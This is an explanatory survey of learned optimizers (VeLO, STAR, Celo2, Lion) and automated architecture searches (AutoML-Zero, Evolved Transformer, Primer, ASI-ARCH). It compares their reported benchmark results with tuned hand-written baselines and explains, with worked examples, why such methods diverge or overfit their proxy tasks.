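| Teaching a simulated ant to walk | Scored well below Adam with one training method and never moved with another |

All of these tests went beyond VeLO's meta-training, in which few models had as many as 25 million weights and every run started from random weights. On a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the weights grew extremely large. A small penalty on large weights fixed this but gave users a setting to tune.

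### An independent test

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) tested VeLO on four tasks from a benchmark by MLCommons, the industry group that also organized the AlgoPerf competition. The tasks were predicting clicks on advertisements (Criteo), reconstructing medical scans (FastMRI), classifying photographs (ImageNet) and predicting properties of molecules (OGBG). The paper compared VeLO with five hand-written optimizers at their default settings. The table shows the loss after a fixed number of steps, and lower is better.

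| Task | Training loss, best of five | Training loss, VeLO | Validation loss, best of five | Validation loss, VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
| FastMRI | 0.2692 | 0.2804 | 0.2850 | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 1.6345 | 1.5017 |
| OGBG | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0462 | 0.0522 |

Picking the best of five hand-written optimizers after the fact gives them an advantage. But untuned Adam alone reached a lower training loss than VeLO on three of the four tasks, although the difference on Criteo was tiny.

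Rezk and colleagues also set targets for each task and measured how long each optimizer took to reach them. Adam reached all four training targets within the time limit. VeLO reached only the OGBG target, taking 13,215 seconds compared with Adam's 9,277. On validation data, VeLO reached three of the four targets and Adam only one. They suggest that VeLO did better on validation data because it fitted the training data less closely, which helps on tasks where networks overfit. VeLO is also slower per step, so it took fewer steps in the time allowed, which has much the same effect as stopping training early.

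VeLO's users have to declare in advance how many steps a run will have. Rezk and colleagues tried declaring all the steps that would fit into the time limit and 75 per cent of that number. Of these two settings, VeLO reached the training target on Criteo only with 75 per cent and on OGBG only with 100 per cent.

The OGBG result is clear, because the final training scores were 76.6 with the full length and 72.6 with the shorter one, against a target of 75.9. The Criteo result is weaker, because the average final loss was slightly above the target with both settings, so the shorter run may have dipped below it by chance. When the researchers limited steps instead of time, the 100 per cent setting also reached the Criteo target, which was slightly easier in that test. Hand-written schedules that lower the learning rate also depend on the run length, so VeLO is no worse in this respect, but its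 developers had presented it as needing no tuning.

The design of the independent test favoured VeLO, because Rezk and colleagues chose tasks close to those in VeLO's meta-training and left the baselines untuned. VeLO's developers had tested it on six tasks from an earlier version of the same benchmark, giving Adam 20 trials on each. VeLO matched or beat the best Adam trial on five of them, including translation and speech recognition, which were not used in meta-training. The exception was OGBG, the only task on which Rezk and colleagues found VeLO best at reducing the training loss. Results that change this much with the task and the baseline settings are weak evidence of VeLO's average advantage.

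The average advantage matters because VeLO reduces total compute only if its users save more than the 4,000 TPU-months its meta-training took. If it cut training compute by a tenth on average, people would have to use it on work that would otherwise take 40,000 TPU-months before they had saved that much.

### Why a good step size can diverge on a new task

In the earlier example with a single weight and the loss ½w², gradient descent diverged at learning rates above 2. That limit depends on the curvature, which is why an optimizer can work well on familiar tasks and diverge on others. If the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, a step with learning rate η changes w to

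(1 − ηh) × w

Repeated steps approach the minimum only if |1 − ηh| < 1, which means that η must lie between 0 and 2/h.

Suppose an optimizer has learned to use a step size of η = 0.1 on tasks with curvature h of up to 10. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w halves with each step at h = 5 and reaches the minimum in a single step at h = 10. At h = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands 50 per cent further away on the other side. After ten steps, w is 58 times as large as at the start and the loss is more than 3,000 times as large. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and this optimizer diverges if h is above 20 in any one of them.

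Long runs can fail because of much smaller errors. If the optimizer moves slightly uphill in some direction, with η = −0.0001 and h = 1, each step multiplies w by 1.0001. Over 2,000 steps, the loss in that direction grows by about half. Improvements in other directions can easily hide this, so meta-training on short runs does little to correct the error. Over 20,000 steps, the loss in that direction grows 55-fold.

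### STAR adds a hand-written step

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, used a similar analysis to design a more stable optimizer called STAR. It adds a hand-written descent step, based on Adam and a momentum method, to the learned one. If α is the learning rate of the hand-written part and p that of the learned part, a run is stable when

0 < (α + p) × h < 2

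At h = 10, the learned part alone would have to lie between 0 and 0.2. With α = 0.05, it can lie between −0.05 and 0.15, so it can point slightly uphill without causing divergence, but its largest downhill steps must be smaller.

To discourage large steps, Harrison and colleagues penalized large weights in the learned network during meta-training. They also divided its output by a running measure of the gradient's size, as Adam does. In their simplified model, this division replaces h with its square root in the stability condition. For η = 0.1 and h = 25, the factor is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 instead of −1.5, so the run converges.

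STAR has only about 200 weights. The researchers meta-trained it on one small image classifier, in runs of 2,000 steps. Without their changes, the same optimizer diverged in longer runs, while STAR remained stable for almost a hundred times as many steps. STAR also trained a Transformer with 175 times as many weights as the classifier.

STAR still needed some tuning because the best penalty strength differed between tasks. Although STAR was stable, its best version had a median speed of only 0.39 times that of the tuned baselines in VeLO's comparison on 109 tasks. That version had been meta-trained on only one task, so the result does not show how well the design would do with more. VeLO has no hand-written descent step, and its developers relied on meta-training across a wide range of tasks to make it stable.

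### Celo2 fixes the length of the step

Later researchers tried to get better results with less compute. Celo (2025) took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train, but it learned a schedule for its step sizes as well as an update rule, and it failed on large models. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) dropped the learned schedule. Its optimizer, released in February, took 4.5 GPU-hours to meta-train. VeLO had taken about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

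Celo2 has no LSTM. A single small network, with two layers of eight units, puts out a raw update Δ for each weight. Celo2 then rescales the updates for each tensor to a fixed size:

new w = w − η × Δ / RMS(Δ)

RMS(Δ) is the root mean square of the updates in the tensor, a measure of their typical size. If a tensor had two weights with raw updates of 0.3 and −0.4, the rescaled values would be 0.85 and −1.13. Raw updates of 30 and −40 would give the same result. So if an unfamiliar task makes the network's outputs a hundred times too large, the steps stay the same length. Steps of fixed length can still overshoot or go in the wrong direction, but they cannot grow from one step to the next as they did in the example with h = 25.

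The user sets η, usually with a schedule that raises it briefly at the start and then lowers it. The best peak value ranged from 0.00046 for a language model with 30 million weights to 0.00002 for one with 1.3 billion. Using the smaller model's value on the larger one would make the steps 23 times too long. Celo2 therefore leaves users to tune η, one of the hardest problems that VeLO was meant to solve for them.

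The four meta-training tasks were to train classifiers on 8 × 8 pixel images for 100 to 2,000 steps. Moudgil and colleagues made these tasks more varied by randomly rescaling the networks' weights, which changes the gradients. They measured how much each choice mattered by training the 30-million-weight language model with a simpler version of Celo2.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Full recipe | 3.812 |
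| No rescaling of updates | 3.961 |
| Rescaling of updates only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| No random rescaling of weights in meta-training | 4.417 |

Varying the tasks mattered most. Fixing the length of the updates helped only when it was also done during meta-training, so the network could adapt to it.

Celo2 remained stable on the model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than the networks in its meta-training, and outperformed both VeLO and tuned AdamW. On an image Transformer, with runs 25 times longer than any in meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score. These results do not mean that extra meta-training is useless, because Celo2 also differs from VeLO in its design, and in these tests its learning rate was tuned over several values while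 VeLO ran without tuning.

### How much the learned part adds

Celo2 also includes hand-written methods. It orthogonalizes the updates to matrices of weights, which evens out each update's strength across directions. This technique comes from Muon, which appeared in 2024, two years after VeLO. For other weights, such as those that represent words, Celo2 uses Adam. Moudgil and colleagues compared Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million weights. Muon reached a validation loss of 3.3564, and the standard version of Celo2 reached 3.3679. A version of Celo2 with a smaller step for matrices reached 3.3559.

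This last version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of its learned network instead of a running average of gradients. Replacing that average with the network's output lowered the final loss by just 0.0005, which is too small to count as a win on one task. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, so it may help more when training stops early.

Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 in July 2026 by meta-training it with their method, which resumes runs near the point of failure and uses a hand-written optimizer as a guide. Meta-training still took less than seven GPU-hours. The improved version beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. At 1.3 billion weights, Muon had the lowest loss, but the improved version still clearly beat the original. They conclude that their learned optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong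 hand-written ones.

A test on the model with 124 million weights would have picked the wrong optimizer for the one with 1.3 billion. The improved Celo2 did not diverge at the larger size, but its updates were less effective than Muon's, which suggests that stability was only part of the problem. Celo2 had been meta-trained only on networks with one layer of 32 units, which provide little information about how updates should change as models grow. Huang and colleagues think larger-scale meta-training is crucial but lacked the computing power to try it. They also suggest combining their method with ways of setting up networks that keep the best settings similar across model sizes.

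Their image experiments show another cost of switching optimizers. They trained two standard networks on ImageNet and compared AdamW with several learned optimizers.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | Image Transformer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Small learned optimizer, usual meta-training | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Small learned optimizer, new meta-training | 74.08 | 75.15 |
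| Celo2, usual meta-training | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2, new meta-training | 76.11 | 76.42 |

Better meta-training greatly improved the small optimizer, which has neither orthogonalization nor fixed-length updates, but added less than a point to Celo2. The learned optimizers needed more strongly distorted training images than AdamW to get their best results, and they overfitted with the distortions that suited AdamW. A user who replaced AdamW in a well-tuned training recipe and changed nothing else might therefore see little benefit at first.

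Few people use learned optimizers. Moudgil and colleagues attribute this to the amount of compute meta-training takes and to poor results on tasks it didn't cover. Celo2's meta-training takes little compute, and anyone can download the finished optimizer. But Celo2 stores about five numbers for each weight in the model, compared with three for Adam, and orthogonalization makes training take about 1.3 times as long. Muon also needs orthogonalization, but it doesn't run an extra network or depend on a set of meta-training tasks. Muon is currently the better choice for someone who is training a model with more than a billion weights and has to tune the learning rate either way.

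## AutoML-Zero and Lion: searching for algorithms as readable programs

VeLO and Celo2 store most of their update rules as network weights, which are hard for people to read. Two other Google projects searched for learning algorithms written as short programs. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved whole learning algorithms from school-level mathematical operations. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searched only for an optimizer and found Lion, a six-statement rule that Google has used in production. In later tests on language models, Lion roughly matched a well-tuned AdamW at small sizes but usually performed worse relative to it as the models grew.

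### Three functions and a small memory

An AutoML-Zero program consists of three functions that share a small memory. Setup runs once and sets starting values. Predict takes one example, such as an image's pixels, and writes a prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then receives the right answer and can change anything in memory, including the weights. During training, the system alternates between Predict and Learn. Afterwards, it runs Predict alone on new examples to score the program.

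Each line of a program applies one operation to numbers, vectors or matrices. Real and colleagues chose 65 operations that students typically learn by the end of high school, including arithmetic, trigonometry, matrix multiplication and random numbers. They left out derivatives, so a program that learns by gradient descent has to compute the gradient from simpler operations.

The main search starts with empty programs. In each cycle, the system deletes the oldest program and copies the winner of a ten-program tournament, usually with a mutation. Because deletion is by age, a program with one lucky score cannot stay in the population for long. A mutation adds or removes a line, replaces a whole function with random lines, or changes one input, output or constant. The system is twice as likely to remove a line as to add one, in order to limit bloat.

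Many mutations have no effect, such as a new line that writes a value the program never reads. To avoid scoring the same behavior twice, the system trains each new program on ten examples, truncates its predictions on those and ten others, and combines the 20 results into a fingerprint. If it has seen the fingerprint before, it reuses the old score. This made the search four times faster. The duplicate stays in the population because the next mutation may affect it differently. The system also stops training programs whose accuracy falls below a minimum, which rises as the population improves.

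In a smaller version of the experiment, none of 30 runs without the fingerprints beat a plain neural network, compared with 13 per cent of runs with them. Adding a second image dataset raised that share to 27 per cent, and early stopping raised it to 53 per cent.

### One program in ten million

Real and colleagues used random search to measure how rare good programs are. One of the easiest tasks was to learn a linear formula with eight inputs. They allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the number of lines to match it. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written linear learner. On harder variants, the figure fell as low as one in a trillion. At 10,000 programs a second, the fastest rate the system reached, one processor core would need about three years to find one such program.

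Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the linear task, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. By contrast, random search was hard to beat in architecture search, because people had filled the search spaces with designs that work.

The researchers then tried a nonlinear task, using data labelled by small "teacher" networks with random weights. They again allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs, with three kinds in Predict and eight in Learn. Later experiments allowed 58 in each. For a program with three lines in Predict and nine in Learn, the shorter lists reduce the number of possible sequences of operations by a factor of about 400 billion, before counting the choice of memory addresses. The search still had to put the operations in a working order, but people had chosen which operations it could use.

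The number of tasks also affected what the search found. When the search used a single teacher, the winning program contained the teacher's weights as constants. With many teachers, no fixed weights would fit them all, so the search produced a two-layer network that learned its weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients from the last layer back to the first.

### Known techniques from an open search

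For the main experiments, Real and colleagues allowed the longer lists of operations and used real pictures. Each task was to tell two classes of picture apart after a random matrix compressed each picture to between 8 and 256 numbers. The researchers used some pairs of classes for the search and kept others for choosing among the results. Each experiment used 10,000 processes and typically ran for five days. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a two-layer network on the unseen pairs.

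The researchers took the best program, tuned its constants and tested it on full-size CIFAR-10 images. They gave the hand-designed baselines as much compute for tuning as the evolved program had used for discovery and tuning combined. They also tested the evolved program on three other datasets.

| Source of the two-class tasks | Evolved program (%) | Two-layer network (%) | Linear classifier (%) |
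|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.06 | 82.22 | 77.65 |
| SVHN | 88.12 | 85.14 | 59.58 |
| ImageNet, reduced pictures | 80.78 | 78.44 | 76.44 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 98.60 | 98.21 | 97.90 |

The program transferred well, but the baselines were simple. Its language could not express convolutions, which most image networks of the time used.

The program used several techniques that people already knew. It added noise to its input, multiplied inputs together in pairs, rescaled each gradient to a fixed length, and made predictions with the sum of its weights from all training steps. Removing the summed weights lowered accuracy by 4.11 points, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16.

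Other searches started from the two-layer network and changed the training conditions. A falling learning rate appeared in all 30 runs when programs had only 10 passes through the data, but in just 3 of 30 when they had 100. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the learning rate from the average weight. Real and colleagues could read this code but did not know why it helped.

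By reading the code, the researchers also found a fault that would have been hard to find inside a neural network. Some programs used the length of a vector as their learning rate, because it happened to have a suitable value on the small tasks. On larger inputs, the length changed and accuracy could drop dramatically. The researchers replaced these lines with constants they could tune, which restored the accuracy.

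Real and colleagues cite Lenat's Eurisko and Schmidhuber's thesis as earlier work with similar goals, but did not require programs to improve themselves. The rules for mutation and selection stayed fixed.

### A search that starts from AdamW

Chen and colleagues evolved only the update rule, not the network or the gradient computation. Each program receives the weights, the gradient, the learning rate and two stored numbers per weight, and returns an update. Programs can use about 45 mathematical functions and be any number of lines long.

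Good programs were rare here too. The best of 2 million random programs was clearly worse than AdamW on a test task that needed little compute. The researchers therefore started every search from 1,000 copies of AdamW. Evolution beat both random search and a search that changed only AdamW's constants, even though each of these had four times as much compute.

The proxy tasks were small enough to finish within 20 minutes on one TPU chip. The image task, for example, trained a three-layer network on a tenth of ImageNet, with pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Each search ran on 100 chips for about three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but it trained networks with only about a tenth of them because the rest were duplicates. Unlike AutoML-Zero, this system detected duplicates without running them, by tracing how each program calculated its outputs from its inputs.

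The same analysis identified lines that had no effect on the output. By the end, these made up about 70 per cent of the code. Chen and colleagues kept them during the search because each mutation changes only one statement, so a larger improvement may have to build up in unused lines before a further mutation connects them to the output.

The researchers ran five searches, then another round starting from the best program found. Together these took about 3,000 TPU-days, roughly a fortieth of the chip time used for VeLO's meta-training, though on different chips.

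### Overfitting to the proxy tasks

Scores on the proxy tasks kept rising after the programs had started to get worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and measured it by tracking the programs' scores on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In one search, this score began to decline 15 per cent of the way through, while in another it improved until 90 per cent and reached a better value. Half of 50 searches overfitted early, and those that overfitted later tended to find programs that worked better on the larger task. Running several searches is therefore more useful than extending one that has already overfitted.

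The researchers selected among the results in stages. They tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the proxy, then tested only those that beat the baseline on a task 100 times larger than the proxy. Suppose 100 programs enter and 10 pass the first stage. If a proxy run takes one unit of compute, the two stages take 100 × 10 + 10 × 100 = 2,000 units, compared with 10,000 for testing every program on the largest task.

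This removes programs that fail at 10 or 100 times the size of the proxy tasks, but not those that fail only at larger sizes. Some of the intended uses were more than 10,000 times larger.

### From 21 statements to six

The program that became Lion had 21 statements. An automatic step removed those that had no effect, leaving 12, and researchers then reduced these to six. Three of the 12 statements divided a number by the square root of its own square, which always gives 1 or −1, so a single sign function could replace them. The researchers also removed an arcsine and a limit on the gradient after finding that quality did not suffer.

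One simplification changed the rule itself. With g for the gradient and v for the stored average, the evolved program calculated

m = 0.1g + 0.9v

new v = −0.109g + 1.109m

Substituting the first line into the second gives a new v of about 0.998v + 0.002g. Chen and colleagues rounded 1.109 to 1.1, which gives 0.99v + 0.01g, so old gradients fade over about 100 steps instead of about 560. The researchers describe the two versions as equivalent, but the length of Lion's default memory is partly a result of this rounding.

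In the final version, m is the stored average, η the learning rate and λ the strength of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

new w = w − η × (sign(c) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g

If w = 0.5, m = 0.02, g = −0.3, η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, then c = 0.018 − 0.030 = −0.012, so its sign is −1. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.001 × (−1 + 0.05) = 0.50095, and it would be the same if the gradient were −30. The new average is 0.0198 − 0.003 = 0.0168.

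The latest gradient determined the direction of this step, but the stored average is still positive. If the next gradient is zero, the weight will move down again. The two averages let Lion respond quickly to a new gradient while still taking many earlier ones into account. When Chen and colleagues used a single average for both purposes, an image Transformer reached at most 79.90 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.77 for Lion and 80.12 for AdamW.

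Because sign(c) is +1 or −1 for almost every weight, Lion usually makes larger updates than AdamW at the same learning rate. In the researchers' examples, its best learning rate was a tenth of AdamW's, and its weight decay was ten times as strong. Lion stores one number per weight instead of AdamW's two, which in one case halved the number of chips needed for training.

### Results against tuned baselines

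Chen and colleagues reported their largest gains on images. Lion cut the computing needed to pre-train image classifiers by up to a factor of five, and the steps needed to train an image generator by a factor of 2.3. On two small text collections, Lion trained language models up to twice as fast as AdamW. But on a much larger collection, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights reached the same perplexity with Lion as with Adafactor, a hand-written optimizer that uses less memory than Adam. Chen and colleagues suggest that optimizers differ less when datasets are large and high-quality.

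Part of any reported gain may come from a badly tuned baseline. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made it twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. They tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately and measured speed-ups much as VeLO's developers had, but counted training data instead of steps.

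Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its speed relative to AdamW declined as models grew from 130 to 520 million weights. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1, so comparing them at the same setting would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. At 124 million weights, Lion did poorly when each step used a small batch of text but matched AdamW with large batches, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' earlier finding that Lion works better with large batches. At that size, Lion also beat AdamW when the learning rate rose more slowly at the start of training. At 720 million weights, however, Lion did poorly even with batches of a million tokens (words or parts of words).

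*LionMuon* (2026) reports a result more favourable to Lion, which did better than AdamW but worse than Muon on a model with 355 million weights. The researchers carried over their settings from a model with 124 million weights, so AdamW may not have performed at its best.

The hand-written Muon's lead over AdamW has also shrunk in larger models. Wen and colleagues measured a speed-up of 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights and 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. They predict from fitted curves that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. *PAN 2* (2026) reports that a combination of Muon and AdamW reached a loss 0.010 lower than AdamW alone on an image model with 185 million weights, but only 0.005 lower at 1.52 billion.

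Other tests do not show the same decline. In *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026), Muon kept its lead per training step on image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. But each step took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) similarly found that, on small language models, Muon won with equal data but AdamW won with equal training time. According to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a modified version, MuonH, kept a speed-up of 20 to 30 per cent at 1.2 billion weights, while ordinary Muon gained about 10 per cent.

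*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) compared Muon using a new weight-decay schedule with Muon using the usual constant weight decay. Poor tuning of the constant version had exaggerated the new schedule's gain about tenfold, but the small gain that remained grew with model size. The largest model had only 94 million weights, so this trend may not continue in larger models.

Some developers evidently think Muon is worth using at full scale. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the language models pre-trained with it.

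Lion's search could not have found Muon, because its list of functions did not include matrix multiplication, which Muon needs to orthogonalize its updates. In Wen and colleagues' tests on models below 520 million weights, optimizers that treat weights as matrices were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while those that treat each weight separately averaged less than 1.2 times. The list of functions therefore excluded the fastest group. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search space favoured rules similar to existing ones.

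*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later evolutionary search that also produced sign-based updates, combined with parts of Adam. This is some evidence that Lion's central idea was more than luck, but the later search tested optimizers on runs of only 500 steps, which may favour quick early gains.

### What people can learn by reading a rule

Lion's rule fits in three equations, unlike VeLO's. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that a compact rule is easier to analyse, implement and compare with hand-designed ones.

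One property of Lion takes only a line of algebra to prove. Suppose a weight lies between −1/λ and 1/λ, and ηλ is less than 1. After one step, its size is at most

(1 − ηλ) × 1/λ + η = 1/λ

so it can never leave that range. With λ = 10, which Chen and colleagues used for one image model, a weight that starts between −0.1 and 0.1 will stay there however long training lasts. Metz and colleagues, by contrast, had to run their 2020 optimizer to discover its preference for small weights.

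People can also take a readable rule apart. *LionMuon* alternates Lion's steps with Muon's, which take more compute. In its tests on a model with 124 million weights, with every method tuned, the combination reached a lower loss than either optimizer alone.

However, evolved code needs considerable work before it is readable. To interpret AutoML-Zero's best program, Real and colleagues removed six sections one at a time and retuned all the constants after each removal. Two were unnecessary. Even a fully readable rule has to be tested at the model size where people will use it. Lion's equations give no sign that it would match AdamW at 124 million weights but fall behind at 720 million.

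## Automated design of language-model architectures

As with Lion, the advantage of an automatically designed language-model architecture may not last at larger sizes. The advantage may also come from the code or training settings that the discoverers used. It has usually shrunk in tests in other codebases and at larger sizes, though one simple change from 2021 has held up well.

### The Evolved Transformer in another codebase

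A Transformer passes tokens through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from other tokens to each token, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately.

*The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019) used evolution to search for a better layout than the Transformer's. Candidates were scored on English–German translation, which takes far more computing than classifying small pictures. To save computing, the researchers trained only promising candidates for longer and filled the first population with copies of the Transformer. According to Google Research's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures*, these copies started the search among designs already known to be strong. With 7 million weights, the winning design scored 0.7 BLEU points above the Transformer. A larger version matched the original "big" Transformer with 37.6 per cent fewer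 weights.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the Evolved Transformer and dozens of other proposed changes in one codebase, using the same training settings. The table compares the Evolved Transformer (217 million weights) with their standard Transformer (223 million).

| Measure | Transformer | Evolved Transformer |
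|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 26.62 | 26.58 |
| Pre-training loss (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| Summarization (ROUGE-2) | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| Question answering (%) | 23.02 | 24.07 |
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 |

The advantage had disappeared on the same task that the search had used. Chance does not explain the higher loss, because in five shorter runs of each design, the average losses differed by 0.038, with standard deviations of 0.005 or less. But the models were about 30 times larger than the one that had gained 0.7 points, and the standard Transformer included two later improvements.

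Most of the other changes did not help either. Most of those that did were small, such as a new activation function (the simple function that a unit applies to its input), added weights or computation, or came from the codebase used for the tests. Narang and colleagues conclude that changes to the Transformer often fail to transfer between codebases and tasks. They asked the creators of 12 techniques to check the new code, and all six who replied found it correct.

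Fixed settings may have favoured the standard Transformer, since people had tuned them for it. To test this, the researchers tried 25 configurations for one variant, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the standard model's 2.182. Other variants might have gained more from tuning.

### Primer's two simple changes

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) searched among programs built from basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, without ready-made attention layers. Because 78 per cent of random programs as long as the Transformer's could not train for more than five minutes, this search also started from copies of the Transformer. The target was the lowest perplexity after a day of training on one TPU chip. As a proxy, the system trained candidates for at most seven hours and stopped weak ones early, which reduced the average training time to 1.1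 hours. After about 25,000 candidates, the researchers retrained the best 100 and chose the winner.

They then tested the winner's changes separately in two codebases. Two changes produced most of the gain:

- **Squared activation.** The Transformer's usual activation function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. Primer squares the result, so 3 becomes 9 and −2 becomes 0.
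- **Short convolutions in attention.** Attention computes three lists of numbers for each token, called its query, key and value. Primer blends each number with the corresponding numbers for the two preceding tokens, using learned weights.

The other changes were less useful. Multiplying some values by −1.12 made no difference, and sharing weights between queries and keys generally hurt. A much wider feed-forward step helped dramatically in models of about 35 million weights, the size used as a proxy in the search, but helped less in larger models. The researchers therefore left it out, whereas copying the whole winning design would have kept a change fitted to the proxy.

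The headline saving came from a 537-million-weight model that reached the final quality of T5, an earlier Google Transformer, with 4.2 times less computing. The researchers also built a stronger baseline by giving T5 a better activation function and a simpler normalization step, two changes that Narang and colleagues had found helpful. The table shows the TPU-hours each model needed.

| Target perplexity | Original T5 | Improved T5 | Primer |
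|---|---|---|---|
| 13.25 | 15,700 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 12.69 | not reached | 16,500 | 8,300 |

Improvements made by people therefore account for most of the saving at the first target, where Primer needed only 17 per cent less computing than the improved T5. At the second target, Primer needed half as much computing as the improved T5. The ratio of T5's computing to Primer's grows because progress slows late in training, so the weaker model needs many more steps to match a slightly lower perplexity. David So and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could inflate this ratio by training the baseline for longer than necessary, and say they copied T5's published schedule to avoid doing so.

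At 1.9 billion weights, Primer used a third as much computing as a Transformer to reach the same performance, but that Transformer lacked the improvements in the stronger baseline. When trained instead to fill in masked text, Primer did no better than the stronger baseline.

Later work supports the short convolutions. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu added similar convolutions at several points in a layer and found they helped both Transformers and other designs. Mamba2, a language model without ordinary attention, includes a short convolution. When Allen-Zhu removed it, performance fell to the level of GLA, a much weaker design.

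### Agents that write their own designs

Primer's mutations were random, whereas ASI-ARCH, the system in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (Liu, Nan and colleagues, 2025), used language models to propose changes. First described in July 2025, ASI-ARCH searched for better forms of linear attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size summary, usually a matrix, after each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work, but the summary can lose details. DeltaNet, the starting design for the search, uses its matrix to predict the value it is about to store, then writes only the correction.

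In each round, one agent modifies a design chosen at random from the ten best, using four others as examples. It writes the code and the reasons for the change. A second agent trains the model and repairs programming errors, and a third compares the results with those of related designs. The agents can consult lessons extracted from nearly 100 research papers. The first stage tested 1,773 designs with 20 million weights each, using about 10,000 GPU-hours, or less than six per design.

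The 2025 version contrasts ASI-ARCH with older searches confined to spaces defined by people. ASI-ARCH's agents write code, which can express far more designs than a list of layer types, but people still restricted the search. Every design had to modify DeltaNet's layer, keep the same inputs and outputs, and use computation that grows more slowly than the square of the text length. The language model that produced the designs also stayed the same, so better designs did not improve it.

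The system ranks designs by

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(loss improvement) + σ(benchmark improvement) + judge's rating]

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and no improvement over DeltaNet gives 0.5. The judge is another language model. It rates a design from 1 to 10, with DeltaNet fixed at 5 and its successor, Gated DeltaNet, at 10, and the system converts the rating to the same range. The judge considers novelty, complexity and efficiency as well as the measured results.

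Liu, Nan and colleagues added the judge because a search guided only by numerical scores may learn to raise them without producing better designs. But the judge's rating is also a proxy. If the system divides ratings by ten, a rise from 5 to 8 adds as much fitness as a rise in the benchmark term from 0.5 to 0.8, even when the model performs no better. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which reports the same results for the same five finalists under another system's name, describes early progress as driven by benchmarks and later progress as "broader subjective refinement". Part of the late rise in fitness may therefore reflect the judge's preferences.

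A language model learns by predicting the next token, but a programming mistake can let it see that token in advance, which lowers the loss without any learning. To catch such leaks, the system checks before training that the code hides future tokens. During training, it stops runs with abnormally low loss and sends the design back for repair. It also discards any design whose loss is more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's. At 20 million weights, DeltaNet's loss was 4.57, so the limit was about 4.12, while the lowest loss among the published designs was 4.31. A leak that lowered the loss by only 5 per cent would stay within this limit, and only the code check could catch it.

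### 105 records

The second stage trained selected designs with 340 million weights. In the 2025 version, about 400 designs entered this stage and 106 set records. In the version revised in October 2026, about 150 entered and 105 set records. The revised list leaves out SpectralContextMixer, whose loss at 20 million weights had been 5.15, well above the baselines.

All 105 architectures had a lower loss and a higher benchmark average than Gated DeltaNet after training on a billion tokens, but they did not have to beat one another. The 2025 version plotted the number of such architectures against computing time, found a nearly straight line, and called it a scaling law for scientific discovery. But any process that passes a fixed threshold at a steady rate produces a straight line, even if it learns nothing. If each discovery had made the next one easier, the line would have curved upwards.

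Critics in online discussions suspected that many of the records came from random variation among similar designs. They also asked whether thousands of rounds of selection had overfitted the designs to the benchmarks. The published scores give some support to the first suspicion. The small models answered 500 questions on each of seven benchmarks, 3,500 in all. At an accuracy of about 37 per cent, the choice of questions alone gives the average score a standard error of about 0.8 points. If 1,000 equally good designs had independent errors of this size, the luckiest would score about 2.6 points above average.

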